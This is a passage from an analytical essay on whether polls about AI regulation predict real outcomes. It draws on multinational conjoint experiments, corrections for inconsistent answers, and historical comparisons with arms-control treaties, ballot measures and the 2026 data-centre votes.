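Each person made nine choices, three each about AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Before each set of three, they read a short description of supporters' hopes and critics' fears. The computer chose the proposals' features at random, so any consistent preference for proposals with a particular feature must be due to that feature.

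The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people chose proposals with one feature than with its alternative. A negative number means they preferred the alternative, and "unclear" marks gaps that chance could easily explain.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over technology firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| China | 1.3 (unclear) | 10.5 | −4.0 |
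| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| India | 3.0 (unclear) | 1.6 (unclear) | 5.4 |
| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0 (unclear) | 7.0 |
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4 (unclear) |
| **All seven** | **12.5** | **2.9** | **2.9** |

People chose proposals with a safety goal about 12 percentage points more often than those with an innovation goal, roughly four times the gap on either of the other features. This understates the preference for safety when the two goals competed directly, because both proposals had the same goal in about 43% of pairs. To produce a 12-point gap overall, people must have chosen safety in about 61% of the remaining pairs.

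Americans strongly preferred safety but didn't care, on average, whether the rules were national or international. This is consistent with the University of Maryland's finding that 77% of Americans favoured a treaty on large-scale AI, because people can like a treaty that they expect to make AI safer and be equally happy with national rules that would do the same. But it suggests that the international part of a treaty isn't what attracts them. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, most strongly for warfare, where an agreement between the two countries would arguably matter most.

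An average near zero can also hide two groups with opposite views. Lundgren and Tallberg asked people whether their country should work with others on global problems "even if this reduces" its national sovereignty. Across the seven countries, those who agreed leaned clearly towards international rules, while those who disagreed hardly leaned either way. Left–right ideology made little difference. So people's answers on this feature did follow from a predisposition, the one Hurwitz and Peffley's theory would predict.

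People who saw AI as a risk had a much stronger preference for safety over innovation, but their views on national and international rules differed less from other people's. Someone may therefore say yes to an AI safety treaty because they fear AI, because they like international cooperation, or both. If an accident made more people afraid of AI, support for the treaty might rise without anyone becoming keener on cooperating with China.

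These links are real but weak. The correlation between internationalism and wanting AI regulated at all was 0.23, and the correlation between seeing AI as a risk and wanting regulation was only 0.11. Each attitude was measured with a single question, and measurement error would have weakened the correlations. Even so, a pollster who knew someone's general outlook would often guess their answer wrong.

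### Were people paying attention?

About 39% of respondents failed an attention check, which told them to ignore a question about their news sources and tick only "radio" and "TikTok". The gap between safety and innovation was only slightly larger among those who passed than in the whole sample. If everyone who failed had chosen at random, the gap would have been about 20 points among those who passed. Most people who failed must therefore have been reading the proposals, at least well enough to notice the word "safety".

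Knowledge of AI made little difference either. Only 23% of respondents correctly answered three easy questions about AI, such as which of four companies was known for developing it. They preferred safety about as strongly as everyone else. If the less knowledgeable had mostly been guessing, their preference should have been noticeably weaker.

There are still clear signs of careless answers. People chose the proposal listed first 55.8% of the time, although its features were no better on average. In at least 12% of choices, people must therefore have picked the first proposal only because it was listed first. This made every preference look weaker, but it didn't favour either safety or innovation, because each was equally likely to come first.

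People were randomly assigned to consider the workplace, policing or warfare first. Their preference for safety was about the same in the first and last sets of choices, but their preference for international rules was 2.8 points stronger in the last set, a difference nearly as large as the overall preference. Some people seem to have arrived with a view about safety but settled on one about international rules while taking the survey.

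On the other hand, people wanted international rules more for some uses of AI than for others. The preference was 5 points for warfare and about 2 points each for the workplace and policing. This is a sensible distinction, because weapons affect other countries more than office software does. People choosing at random wouldn't have made it, and people improvising an answer could have made it only by thinking about the question.

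### Correcting for inconsistent choices

Random answers push the result of a choice experiment towards an even split, as they do in an ordinary poll. Suppose 70 of 100 people prefer a safety proposal and 30 prefer an innovation proposal, but each person has a 15% chance of picking the wrong one. Ten or eleven people will wrongly choose innovation and only four or five will wrongly choose safety, because more people prefer safety to begin with. Safety's lead will fall from 40 points (70 to 30) to 28 (64 to 36).

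Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, devised a way to correct this bias. They repeated eight published experiments with new American samples. At the end of each, they showed people their first pair of options again with left and right swapped, and nobody reported noticing the repeat. People made the same choice 73% to 81% of the time, depending on the experiment.

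If everyone has a true preference and makes mistakes at the same rate, *m*, two choices will match when both are right or both are wrong. The share of matching choices, *r*, is therefore:

r = (1 − m)² + m²

A mistake rate of *m* shrinks every gap to (1 − 2m) of its true size. Combining the two gives a simple correction:

true gap = observed gap ÷ √(2r − 1)

Lundgren and Tallberg didn't measure how often people repeated their choices, so *r* is unknown for their survey. If *r* was 75%, in line with the eight experiments, the mistake rate was about 15%, and correcting for it raises the 12-point preference for safety to about 17 points (12 ÷ 0.71). An *r* of 73% would give 18 points, and 81% would give 15. The American experiments left out people who failed an attention check, but the 12-point figure includes them, so *r* could be lower and the correction larger.

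The correction can't create a preference where people are indifferent. It would leave Americans' 0.4-point lean towards international rules well under one point, but would increase China's 4-point preference for national rules to nearly 6.

It also can't show how many people have real opinions, because it assumes that everyone does. Suppose half the public always chooses according to a real preference and the other half chooses at random between the two options. All of the first group and half of the second will repeat their choices, which also makes 75%. The 12-point gap would then be a 24-point gap among people with preferences and no gap among the rest. A researcher who saw only the 12 points and the 75% couldn't distinguish this public from one in which everyone has a preference and the true gap is 17 points.

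Clayton and colleagues describe one situation in which researchers shouldn't use the correction. If people's preferences vary from moment to moment, and they always choose the proposal that appeals to them more at the time, then they are making no mistakes and the original 12 points would be right. Clayton and colleagues doubt that people behave like this, because experiments have found that people often break the rules of consistent choice that the theory requires. Still, this behavior is close to Zaller and Feldman's account of how people answer surveys. The best argument against it here is that people saw the repeated pair only moments later, which left little time for new thoughts to come to mind.

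Inconsistent choices may also come more from the task than from people's opinions. In another of their surveys, Clayton and colleagues asked people ordinary questions about politics and had them make paired choices on similar subjects, then repeated both about a week later. People gave the same answers to the ordinary questions between 87% and 97% of the time, but made the same paired choices only about 80% of the time. Weighing several features at once is difficult even for people who know what they think about each one.

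### From AI in general to AI in war

If people have a general attitude to AI, it should predict their views on specific uses. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) tested this with 9,000 people in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries. In January 2026, respondents rated six military uses of AI on a seven-point scale. The uses ranged from finding supply routes in satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human involvement.

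General attitudes predicted these ratings. Support for military AI was 0.45 points higher for each extra point in how beneficial people thought AI was for society, after allowing for their other views. It was 0.17 points higher for each extra point of hawkishness, meaning willingness to use military force. So people seem to have judged military AI partly as AI and partly as military power. Only about 5% of the variation in support was between countries, and the rest was between people in the same country.

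Moral objections affected support where they were relevant. People who thought that machines should never make life-and-death decisions were no less supportive of military AI overall than others, but they were less supportive of the system that could kill without human involvement. We would expect this if they were applying a principle to the cases it covers. People with a vague dislike of "killer robots" would probably have been less supportive of all six uses.

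People who saw more risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use. Jungherr and colleagues had predicted the opposite. They suggest that people who think AI is dangerous may want their own military to have it before an enemy does. If so, fear of AI could increase support for an arms race as well as for a treaty.

Some people may also choose high numbers on every scale. They would appear to think that AI is very beneficial, very risky and very suitable for the military, but the links between their answers wouldn't reflect their values. This habit can't easily explain why moral objections lowered support for just one of the six uses. But it could have inflated the study's main finding, the link between seeing AI as beneficial and seeing it as suitable for the military. The survey also asked everything at once, so it can't show that people's general attitudes came first or will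 last.

How much people like AI may predict their support for using it better than their support for a treaty. *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 3,524 American adults in 2021, before ChatGPT. Broader values, such as a general dislike of risk and scepticism about technology, were important influences on attitudes to AI. People who expected AI to bring benefits were more supportive of using it, but this expectation didn't affect their views on governing it. A treaty is a form of governance, so if this still holds, enthusiastic chatbot users could be as likely as anyone else to support one.

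### Do the errors cancel out?

Page and Shapiro also argued that public opinion is not mostly noise, because individuals make mistakes in different directions. In a large sample, they said, these mistakes largely cancel out, leaving the public's real preferences.

The argument works well for ratings, as long as the mistakes are random. Suppose 1,000 people rate an AI treaty from 0 to 100, and each rating is typically 20 points too high or too low. The average will typically be off by only about 0.6 points (20 ÷ √1,000). But if the word "safety" also makes everyone's rating 5 points too favourable, the average will be about 5 points too high, even if pollsters interview a million people.

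For yes-or-no questions, even purely random answers don't disappear, because they pull the total towards 50%.

The political scientist Larry Bartels tested whether voters' mistakes cancel out in "Uninformed Votes" (1996), using surveys taken after six American presidential elections. He compared well-informed voters with less informed voters of the same age, income, religion and other traits, and used the difference to estimate how everyone would have voted if fully informed. The average voter's chance of choosing a given candidate differed from this estimate by about ten percentage points. Random differences would have almost cancelled out across the electorate, but presidents seeking re-election did almost five points better than they would have done with fully informed voters, and Democrats almost two points better.

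In 1998, Scott Althaus applied a similar method to opinions on policy. Some social groups are better informed than others, so well-informed opinions carry more weight in some groups' answers, and Althaus found that this distorted the overall results. On many questions, estimated informed opinion differed from the poll result by several points. In a later book, Althaus reported that informed opinion on foreign policy tended to be more supportive of involvement abroad but slightly less supportive of military force. If opinion on AI follows the same pattern, treaties may be more popular with a better-informed public than they look in current polls.

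Both studies assume that uninformed people would think like informed people from similar backgrounds if they knew more, which is hard to check. A nurse who follows politics closely may have different values from one who doesn't, and more information wouldn't remove that difference. So these estimates are better evidence that uninformed people lean in a common direction than of how far they lean.

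Lundgren and Tallberg's results allow a rough version of the same calculation for AI. People who answered all three knowledge questions correctly supported regulating AI more than others with similar backgrounds and outlooks, by 0.26 points on a seven-point scale. If the other 77% became that much more supportive, average support would rise from 5.3 to 5.5, which suggests that a lack of knowledge isn't what makes regulation popular.

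The preference for safety over innovation is less clear. It was similar at both levels of knowledge, but about 8.5 points weaker among well-educated, high-earning professionals and managers than among people who were none of these things. Members of that group may understand AI better, but they may also expect to gain more from it, and the survey can't separate these two explanations.

Three easy questions about AI are also a poor guide to what people would think if they understood the competition between countries. When Pew Research Center asked who was ahead in AI, Americans were three times as likely to name China as the United States. If many of them are wrong, their errors won't cancel out, because nearly all the errors are in the same direction.

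## Do such polls predict what happens when a treaty or vote arrives?

The US Senate has never voted on an AI treaty, so nobody can check polls about one against a vote. But pollsters asked Americans about several earlier treaties while senators were considering them, and voters have decided many policy questions through ballot measures. Some of these results were close to the polls, while others differed by more than 30 points.

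### The Panama Canal treaties

In September 1977 President Jimmy Carter signed two treaties with Panama. One would transfer the Panama Canal to Panama by the end of 1999, and the other would keep it open to ships of all nations. Most polls found that more Americans opposed the treaties than supported them, but the result depended on what the question mentioned. Bernard Roshco, who reviewed the polls in *Public Opinion Quarterly* in 1978, showed that support rose when pollsters said the United States would keep the right to defend the canal.

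In a CBS News/New York Times poll in October 1977, about 3 in 10 people approved of the Panama Canal treaties and about half disapproved. The pollsters then asked how people would feel if the United States could always send in troops to keep the canal open, and more than 6 in 10 approved. Someone with a settled opinion could reasonably disapprove at first and then approve, since the right to send troops removes one of the main objections to giving up the canal. Others may just have found the second question reassuring.

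Senators added conditions spelling out the American right to use force, and in the spring of 1978 they approved each treaty by 68 votes to 32, one more than the two-thirds they needed. The question about troops matched the Senate's decision better than the plain question did. But Ted Smith and Michael Hogan argued in 1987 that public opinion on the treaties themselves had hardly changed during the debate, and that reports of growing support came from comparing differently worded questions.

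Several senators who voted for the treaties lost their seats in 1978 and 1980. Conservative groups had campaigned against them over the canal, but voters were also angry about inflation, so it's hard to say how many senators lost because of the treaties.

### Support for SALT II fell once there was a treaty

SALT II was an agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to limit long-range nuclear weapons. It is probably the closest precedent for an AI treaty with China, because it would have restricted two rivals in a technology that few voters understood. In Louis Harris polls between 1977 and 1979, 67% to 80% of Americans favoured a new arms agreement with the Soviets (Platt 1982, *The Politics of Arms Control and the Strategic Balance*).

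Few of them knew much about it. In 1977 about a third had never heard of SALT, and in January 1979 a large majority didn't know which countries were negotiating. Textbooks usually give the share who could name them as 23%.

Carter and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the treaty in June 1979. NBC News and the Associated Press asked about "this new SALT agreement" in polls before and after the signing.

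| 1979 | Favour | Oppose | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 72% | 19% | 8% |
| July | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| September | 43% | 50% | 7% |

Support fell by 29 points in five months, and opposition rose by almost as much. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, which people often blame for the treaty's failure, didn't happen until December.

Gallup's polls suggest that most people who started paying attention to the treaty after March 1979 turned against it. Gallup reported the views only of people it considered informed about the treaty. In March 1979 the figures were 27% in favour, 9% against and 9% with no opinion. A year later they were 26%, 26% and 9%. These add up to only 45% and 61%, so they appear to be shares of everyone Gallup interviewed. If so, the informed public grew by 16 points, while informed support barely changed and informed opposition almost tripled. Some informed supporters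 may instead have switched sides and been replaced by others, but that explanation is less simple.

Americans still wanted an arms agreement with the Soviet Union, and in late 1980, 83% called reaching one vital. Around the same time, 64% agreed with the newly elected Ronald Reagan that the United States should scrap SALT II and start negotiating again. At least 47% of the public must have held both views, which are consistent. Their general wish to limit nuclear weapons was lasting, but it hadn't committed them to this treaty.

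Part of the problem was that SALT II set equal limits for both sides. In October 1979, 49% of Americans thought the United States needed to be militarily stronger than the Soviet Union, while 43% thought equal strength was enough. Platt blamed the Carter administration more, because it presented the treaty as a modest step towards better ones and so drew attention to its shortcomings. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate to postpone its debate, and senators never voted on the treaty.

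### Rejecting the test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions. In *Holding the CTBT Hostage in the Senate*, the Arms Control Association quotes Secretary of State Madeleine Albright telling senators that 70% of Americans supported the treaty. The Democratic pollster Stanley Greenberg put support at 80%, according to Michael Lubell of the American Physical Society. The Senate rejected the treaty on 13 October 1999, with 48 votes in favour and 51 against.

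Pew Research Center's *Senate Test Ban Vote Little Noticed, Less Understood* (1999) describes a survey that began two days after the Senate rejected the treaty. Only 49% of Americans had heard about the vote, and 21% had heard a lot. Although 70% or 80% had supported the treaty, only 47% called its rejection a bad thing, while 26% called it a good thing.

People who had heard at least something about the senators' reasons were more likely to approve of the rejection (35%, compared with 21% of those who hadn't). They were also slightly more likely to disapprove (49%, compared with 45%). Information may have helped people take a side, or people who already had a side may have followed the news more closely.

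Some campaigners hoped to punish the senators who had voted no. At an Arms Control Association briefing the next day, one speaker said the thing to watch now was whether those senators would suffer politically. In the Pew survey, Democrats claimed to care most about the treaty but had paid less attention to the Senate's vote than Republicans had. Among Democrats, 65% said it was very important to hear the presidential candidates' views on the treaty, but only 17% had heard a lot about the vote, compared with 28% of Republicans.

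There is little sign that opposing the treaty hurt any senator politically. George W. Bush, who also opposed it, won the presidency in 2000. Five Republican senators who had voted against it lost their seats that year, but no good evidence links their defeats to the treaty. Greenberg's explanation was that the test ban, though popular, ranked very low among the public's priorities.

### Gun laws in Nevada and Maine

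Senators can ignore a majority, so their votes are an imperfect test of whether polls measure opinion correctly. In a ballot measure, voters decide the question themselves. In November 2016, Nevada and Maine voted on whether to require background checks for private gun sales, a requirement that is one of the most popular policies in American polling.

In *When public opinion goes to the ballot box*, Grossmann (2022) interviewed the data scientist Jonathan Robinson about the results of votes on background checks for gun sales. Robinson's colleague Christopher Warshaw estimated from surveys that 86% of Nevadans supported checks on all sales, including at gun shows and online, but the Nevada measure got 50.4% of the vote. A similar measure in Maine lost with about 48%, although estimated support there was also far above half.

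In Nevada, many people of the sort who tell pollsters they want background checks must have voted against them, because a difference in turnout between supporters and opponents can't explain the result. If 86% of adults supported the measure and 14% opposed it, opponents would have had to be about six times as likely to vote as supporters to produce a near tie. Even if every opponent had voted, only about 17% of supporters could have done so, and total turnout would have been about 28%, much lower than the actual turnout in that presidential election.

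Random answers to the pollsters can't explain the difference between the poll and the vote either. Random answers pull a poll toward an even split, so the vote should have been more lopsided than the poll, but it was closer. Many people seem to have agreed with a sensible-sounding proposal when a pollster mentioned it, then had second thoughts when they could change the law.

Party loyalty may have given them a reason. Robinson mentioned an analysis showing that Maine's vote on guns followed the presidential vote even more closely than its vote for Congress did. A policy that has support from both parties in a poll can lose much of one party's support during a campaign.

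### Comparing 200 ballots with polls

Background checks were an extreme case. Robinson, Warshaw and the political scientist John Sides compared the results of about 200 state ballot measures, going back to 1958, with estimates of opinion in the same states, and found a correlation of 0.6 to 0.7. Polls therefore help predict which measures will do better than others, but they can be far off on any one measure.

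Proposals that were very popular in polls did worse at the ballot than in the polls, whether they were liberal, such as gun control, or conservative, such as requiring parental consent for a minor's abortion. Morris (2021), in *Yes, you can generally trust issue polling*, noted that differences between voters and other adults might explain why polls overstated support for liberal policies, but not why they also overstated support for popular conservative ones.

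Robinson and his colleagues suspected that people prefer to keep things as they are, a tendency political scientists call status quo bias. An ordinary poll asks whether a policy is a good idea, while a ballot measure makes it obvious that passing it would change the law. The researchers tested this by telling some survey respondents that the policy would be a change. Support fell, mostly among people who were unsure or only weakly in favour.

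In *Ballot Measure Status Quo Bias Survey Experiments*, Robinson and Warshaw (2023) compared survey questions that used ordinary wording, wording that emphasised the change, and the language of real ballots. The questions covered gun checks, marijuana, parental consent and the expansion of Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. They concluded that status quo bias probably explained some but not all of the gap between polls and votes, and the effect didn't always go in the direction they expected.

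Campaigns may explain more. Rogers and Middleton's study of a campaign group in Oregon suggests that two ballot measures would have passed if the group hadn't campaigned against them. But Robinson pointed out that groups favouring stricter gun laws usually had plenty of money, so their opponents didn't simply outspend them.

The way measures reach the ballot could also exaggerate the gap. About 90% of the measures in the study had majority support in the polls, presumably because campaigners prefer to propose things that look popular. If they choose proposals partly because the polls are high, they will pick more proposals whose support the polls overestimated than underestimated. A treaty that governments pursue because it polls well would have the same problem.

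Some polls match the result. The Fulcrum reports that 86% of voters in Maine backed a ban on foreign spending on elections, and that a national survey by the Program for Public Consultation had found 79% in favour. It says polls were also right about term limits and the minimum wage, whereas Robinson counted the minimum wage among the issues where polls overstated support. Both can be right, because minimum-wage measures usually pass, but by less than the polls suggest. A referendum needs only a simple majority, so a 15-point error may not change the outcome when a poll shows 70% in favour. It would matter a lot to anyone relying on such a poll to win the two-thirds of the Senate that a treaty needs.

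### The data-centre votes of November 2026

On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided local measures on data centres. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, found that 40 of 41 measures went against data centres. Voters approved 27 that restricted or opposed them and defeated 13 that would have helped them. Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, used a longer list that included more of Maine's moratoriums and found that 46 of 47 went against data centres.

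This time the polls and the votes were very close. In the typical measure on Lundry's list, 77% voted for the side that wanted to restrict data centres. In the NBC and CBS exit polls, 76% of voters nationally opposed having a data centre in their community. Ohio had 21 of the measures, and an October poll cited by Trapnell (2026) in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* found that 71% of people there favoured a temporary ban on building data centres.

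The near-perfect match between 76% and 77% is partly luck, because the measures probably appeared where opposition was stronger than average. Residents of Wilmington, Ohio, collected signatures to force a vote on four rezonings, while places where nobody objected to a data centre had no reason to hold a vote. But the polls at least indicated the winning side correctly, and the large majorities they found didn't shrink in the vote the way majorities for gun checks did.

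A general reluctance to vote "yes" can't explain these results. Opponents of data centres won 27 of the 28 votes where they needed a "yes" to a restriction, and all 13 where they needed a "no" to a data centre. Status quo bias may still have helped them, because a new data centre changes a town more visibly than a new rule against one. In Nevada, the same bias worked against the side that was ahead in the polls.

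Lundry also found that the majorities depended on what voters were deciding.

| Type of measure | Number | Average vote for the side restricting data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory vote on whether people want data centres | 10 | 81% |
| Decision on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Ban on data centres of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Temporary halt | 7 | 74% |
| Ban above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71% |
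| Procedure for approving developments | 5 | 51% |

The procedural measures didn't mention data centres. They proposed requirements such as a public vote on large developments. One of them, a proposal in Harwood, North Dakota, for independent review of industrial projects, was the restrictive side's only defeat. Voters there may not have connected the proposal with data centres, or may have objected to reviewing other industrial projects.

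Polls showed a similar difference between general and local questions. When Stockton University asked New Jersey voters about data centres nationally, they split 40% to 40%. But 52% opposed data centres in New Jersey, and 65% opposed them in their own town. A forecast based on these answers would have ranged from a close contest to a large defeat for data centres, depending on which question it used.

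People also had specific concerns about data centres. In an OpenAI-funded national poll by TrueDot, higher electricity bills were the most common worry, at 23%. Many communities had been arguing about the issue long before the election. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, linked the results to anger over bills and pollution, and to years of campaigning by Black environmental organisers. By November, many voters in these places had probably heard the developers' case about jobs and tax revenue and still wanted to reject the projects. Most Nevadans in 2016, by contrast, had probably never had to think through how a background check on a private gun sale would work.

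### How 20% can beat 70%

Ballot measures count every vote equally, but elected politicians have to think about which voters they might lose. Suppose a senator's state has 1,000 voters, of whom 700 support an AI treaty, 200 oppose it and 100 have no view. Almost all of the supporters care more about other issues, so only 1% of them would stop voting for the senator if she opposed the treaty. If she supported it, 10% of the opponents would stop voting for her. She would therefore lose 7 votes by opposing the treaty and 20 by supporting it, even though most voters favor it.

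| The senator's vote | Voters who switch to the challenger | Change in the senator's lead |
|---|---|---|
| For the treaty | 20 opponents of the treaty | −4 percentage points |
| Against the treaty | 7 supporters of the treaty | −1.4 percentage points |

When a voter switches, the senator loses one vote and the challenger gains one, so the lead changes by twice the number of people who switch. A senator who wants to be re-elected will vote against the treaty, even though supporters outnumber opponents by more than three to one.

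In this example, the two sides have equal influence when opponents are 3.5 times as likely as supporters to switch (700 ÷ 200). Raising support from 70% to 80% would add only one supporter who would switch. Raising the share of supporters who would switch from 1% to 3% would add 14, and the senator would then lose slightly more votes by opposing the treaty than by supporting it. A poll that reports only the 70% omits the share of supporters who would switch, which matters most to the senator.

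Intensity is hard to measure because people exaggerate it when pollsters ask directly. TrueDot asked a random half of its sample how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. Of everyone in that half, 33% said data centres had influenced their vote. OpenAI had an interest in the lower figure, but both halves answered the same pollster in the same week, so the 24-point gap is good evidence that the question format changed the answers.

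Voters' actions are better evidence than their stated reasons. In the CBS News exit polls, most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area, yet most still voted for Republican candidates. They could oppose a data centre on a ballot measure without giving up anything politically, whereas switching parties would have meant giving up their other preferences. An AI treaty would depend on elected politicians, so its supporters would face the harder choice between the treaty and their other preferences.

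### Who would decide on an AI treaty?

American voters can't vote on a treaty. A president would have to negotiate one with China or other countries and then send it to the Senate, where 34 of the 100 senators could block it. The president could instead ask both houses of Congress to approve an agreement by simple majority, as Richard Nixon did with an interim agreement on nuclear missiles in 1972, or make a more limited agreement without asking Congress. Polls on AI would matter at each stage only if politicians expected to gain or lose by following them.

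Matsusaka found that American states where citizens can propose laws by ballot are more likely to have the policies that most people want. The difference was small on issues that divided the public and very large when one side was far ahead. These states may differ from the rest in other ways, but the finding is another reason not to assume that a legislature will follow a 77% majority.

The Maryland surveys of 2026 found 70–84% support for a treaty on large-scale AI in the competitive states and districts they covered, so senators from those states could vote for one without obviously defying local opinion. But the test ban was about as popular nationally and got only 48 Senate votes. To predict the vote on an AI treaty, we'd also need to know how many people on each side would punish a senator over it, which pollsters haven't measured. AI companies would have good reason to campaign hard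 against strict limits, which could lose them a lot of money, while most supporters would notice little difference in their own lives if the treaty failed.

In these comparisons, the polls that predicted votes best had questions close to what voters would decide, and were taken after people had learned how it might hurt them. The next table applies these two tests to some findings from earlier sections. Of the policies listed, only local data-centre measures would go to a public vote.

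| Poll finding | Specific proposal? | Costs mentioned or already familiar? | Evidence of intensity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64% think AI is developing too quickly | No | No | Weak, since few name AI as a priority |
| 86% support independent safety standards even if they slow AI development | Partly | Only slower development | Weak |
| Respondents split over slowing down if the country might fall behind | No | Yes, falling behind | Weak |
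| 77% favour a treaty on large-scale AI (2026, short question) | Partly | No | None |
| 77% favour a treaty on large-scale AI (2024, with briefing and arguments) | Yes, including inspections | Yes, several objections | None |
| 76% oppose a data centre in their community | Yes | Yes, especially electricity bills | Moderate |

The 2024 Maryland survey comes closest to a useful prediction about a treaty, because respondents knew roughly what the treaty would do and had read objections to it. But Americans in 1979 had also heard of limits on missiles, and they supported them until they heard more about the specific terms. An AI treaty would contain details that no survey has described, such as how much computing power each country could use and what would happen if inspectors found a violation. Opponents would focus on the least popular of those details.

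Knowing that 64% of respondents think AI is moving too fast helps even less in predicting a treaty vote. A senator could satisfy many of them by supporting stricter rules at home, just as senators in 1979 could favour arms control and still oppose SALT II. The split over falling behind may be more useful as a warning, because people debating a treaty would keep raising that risk. But support for a treaty that bound both countries could be higher than that split suggests if people trusted the inspections, just as support for the Panama treaties was higher when pollsters mentioned the right to send troops.
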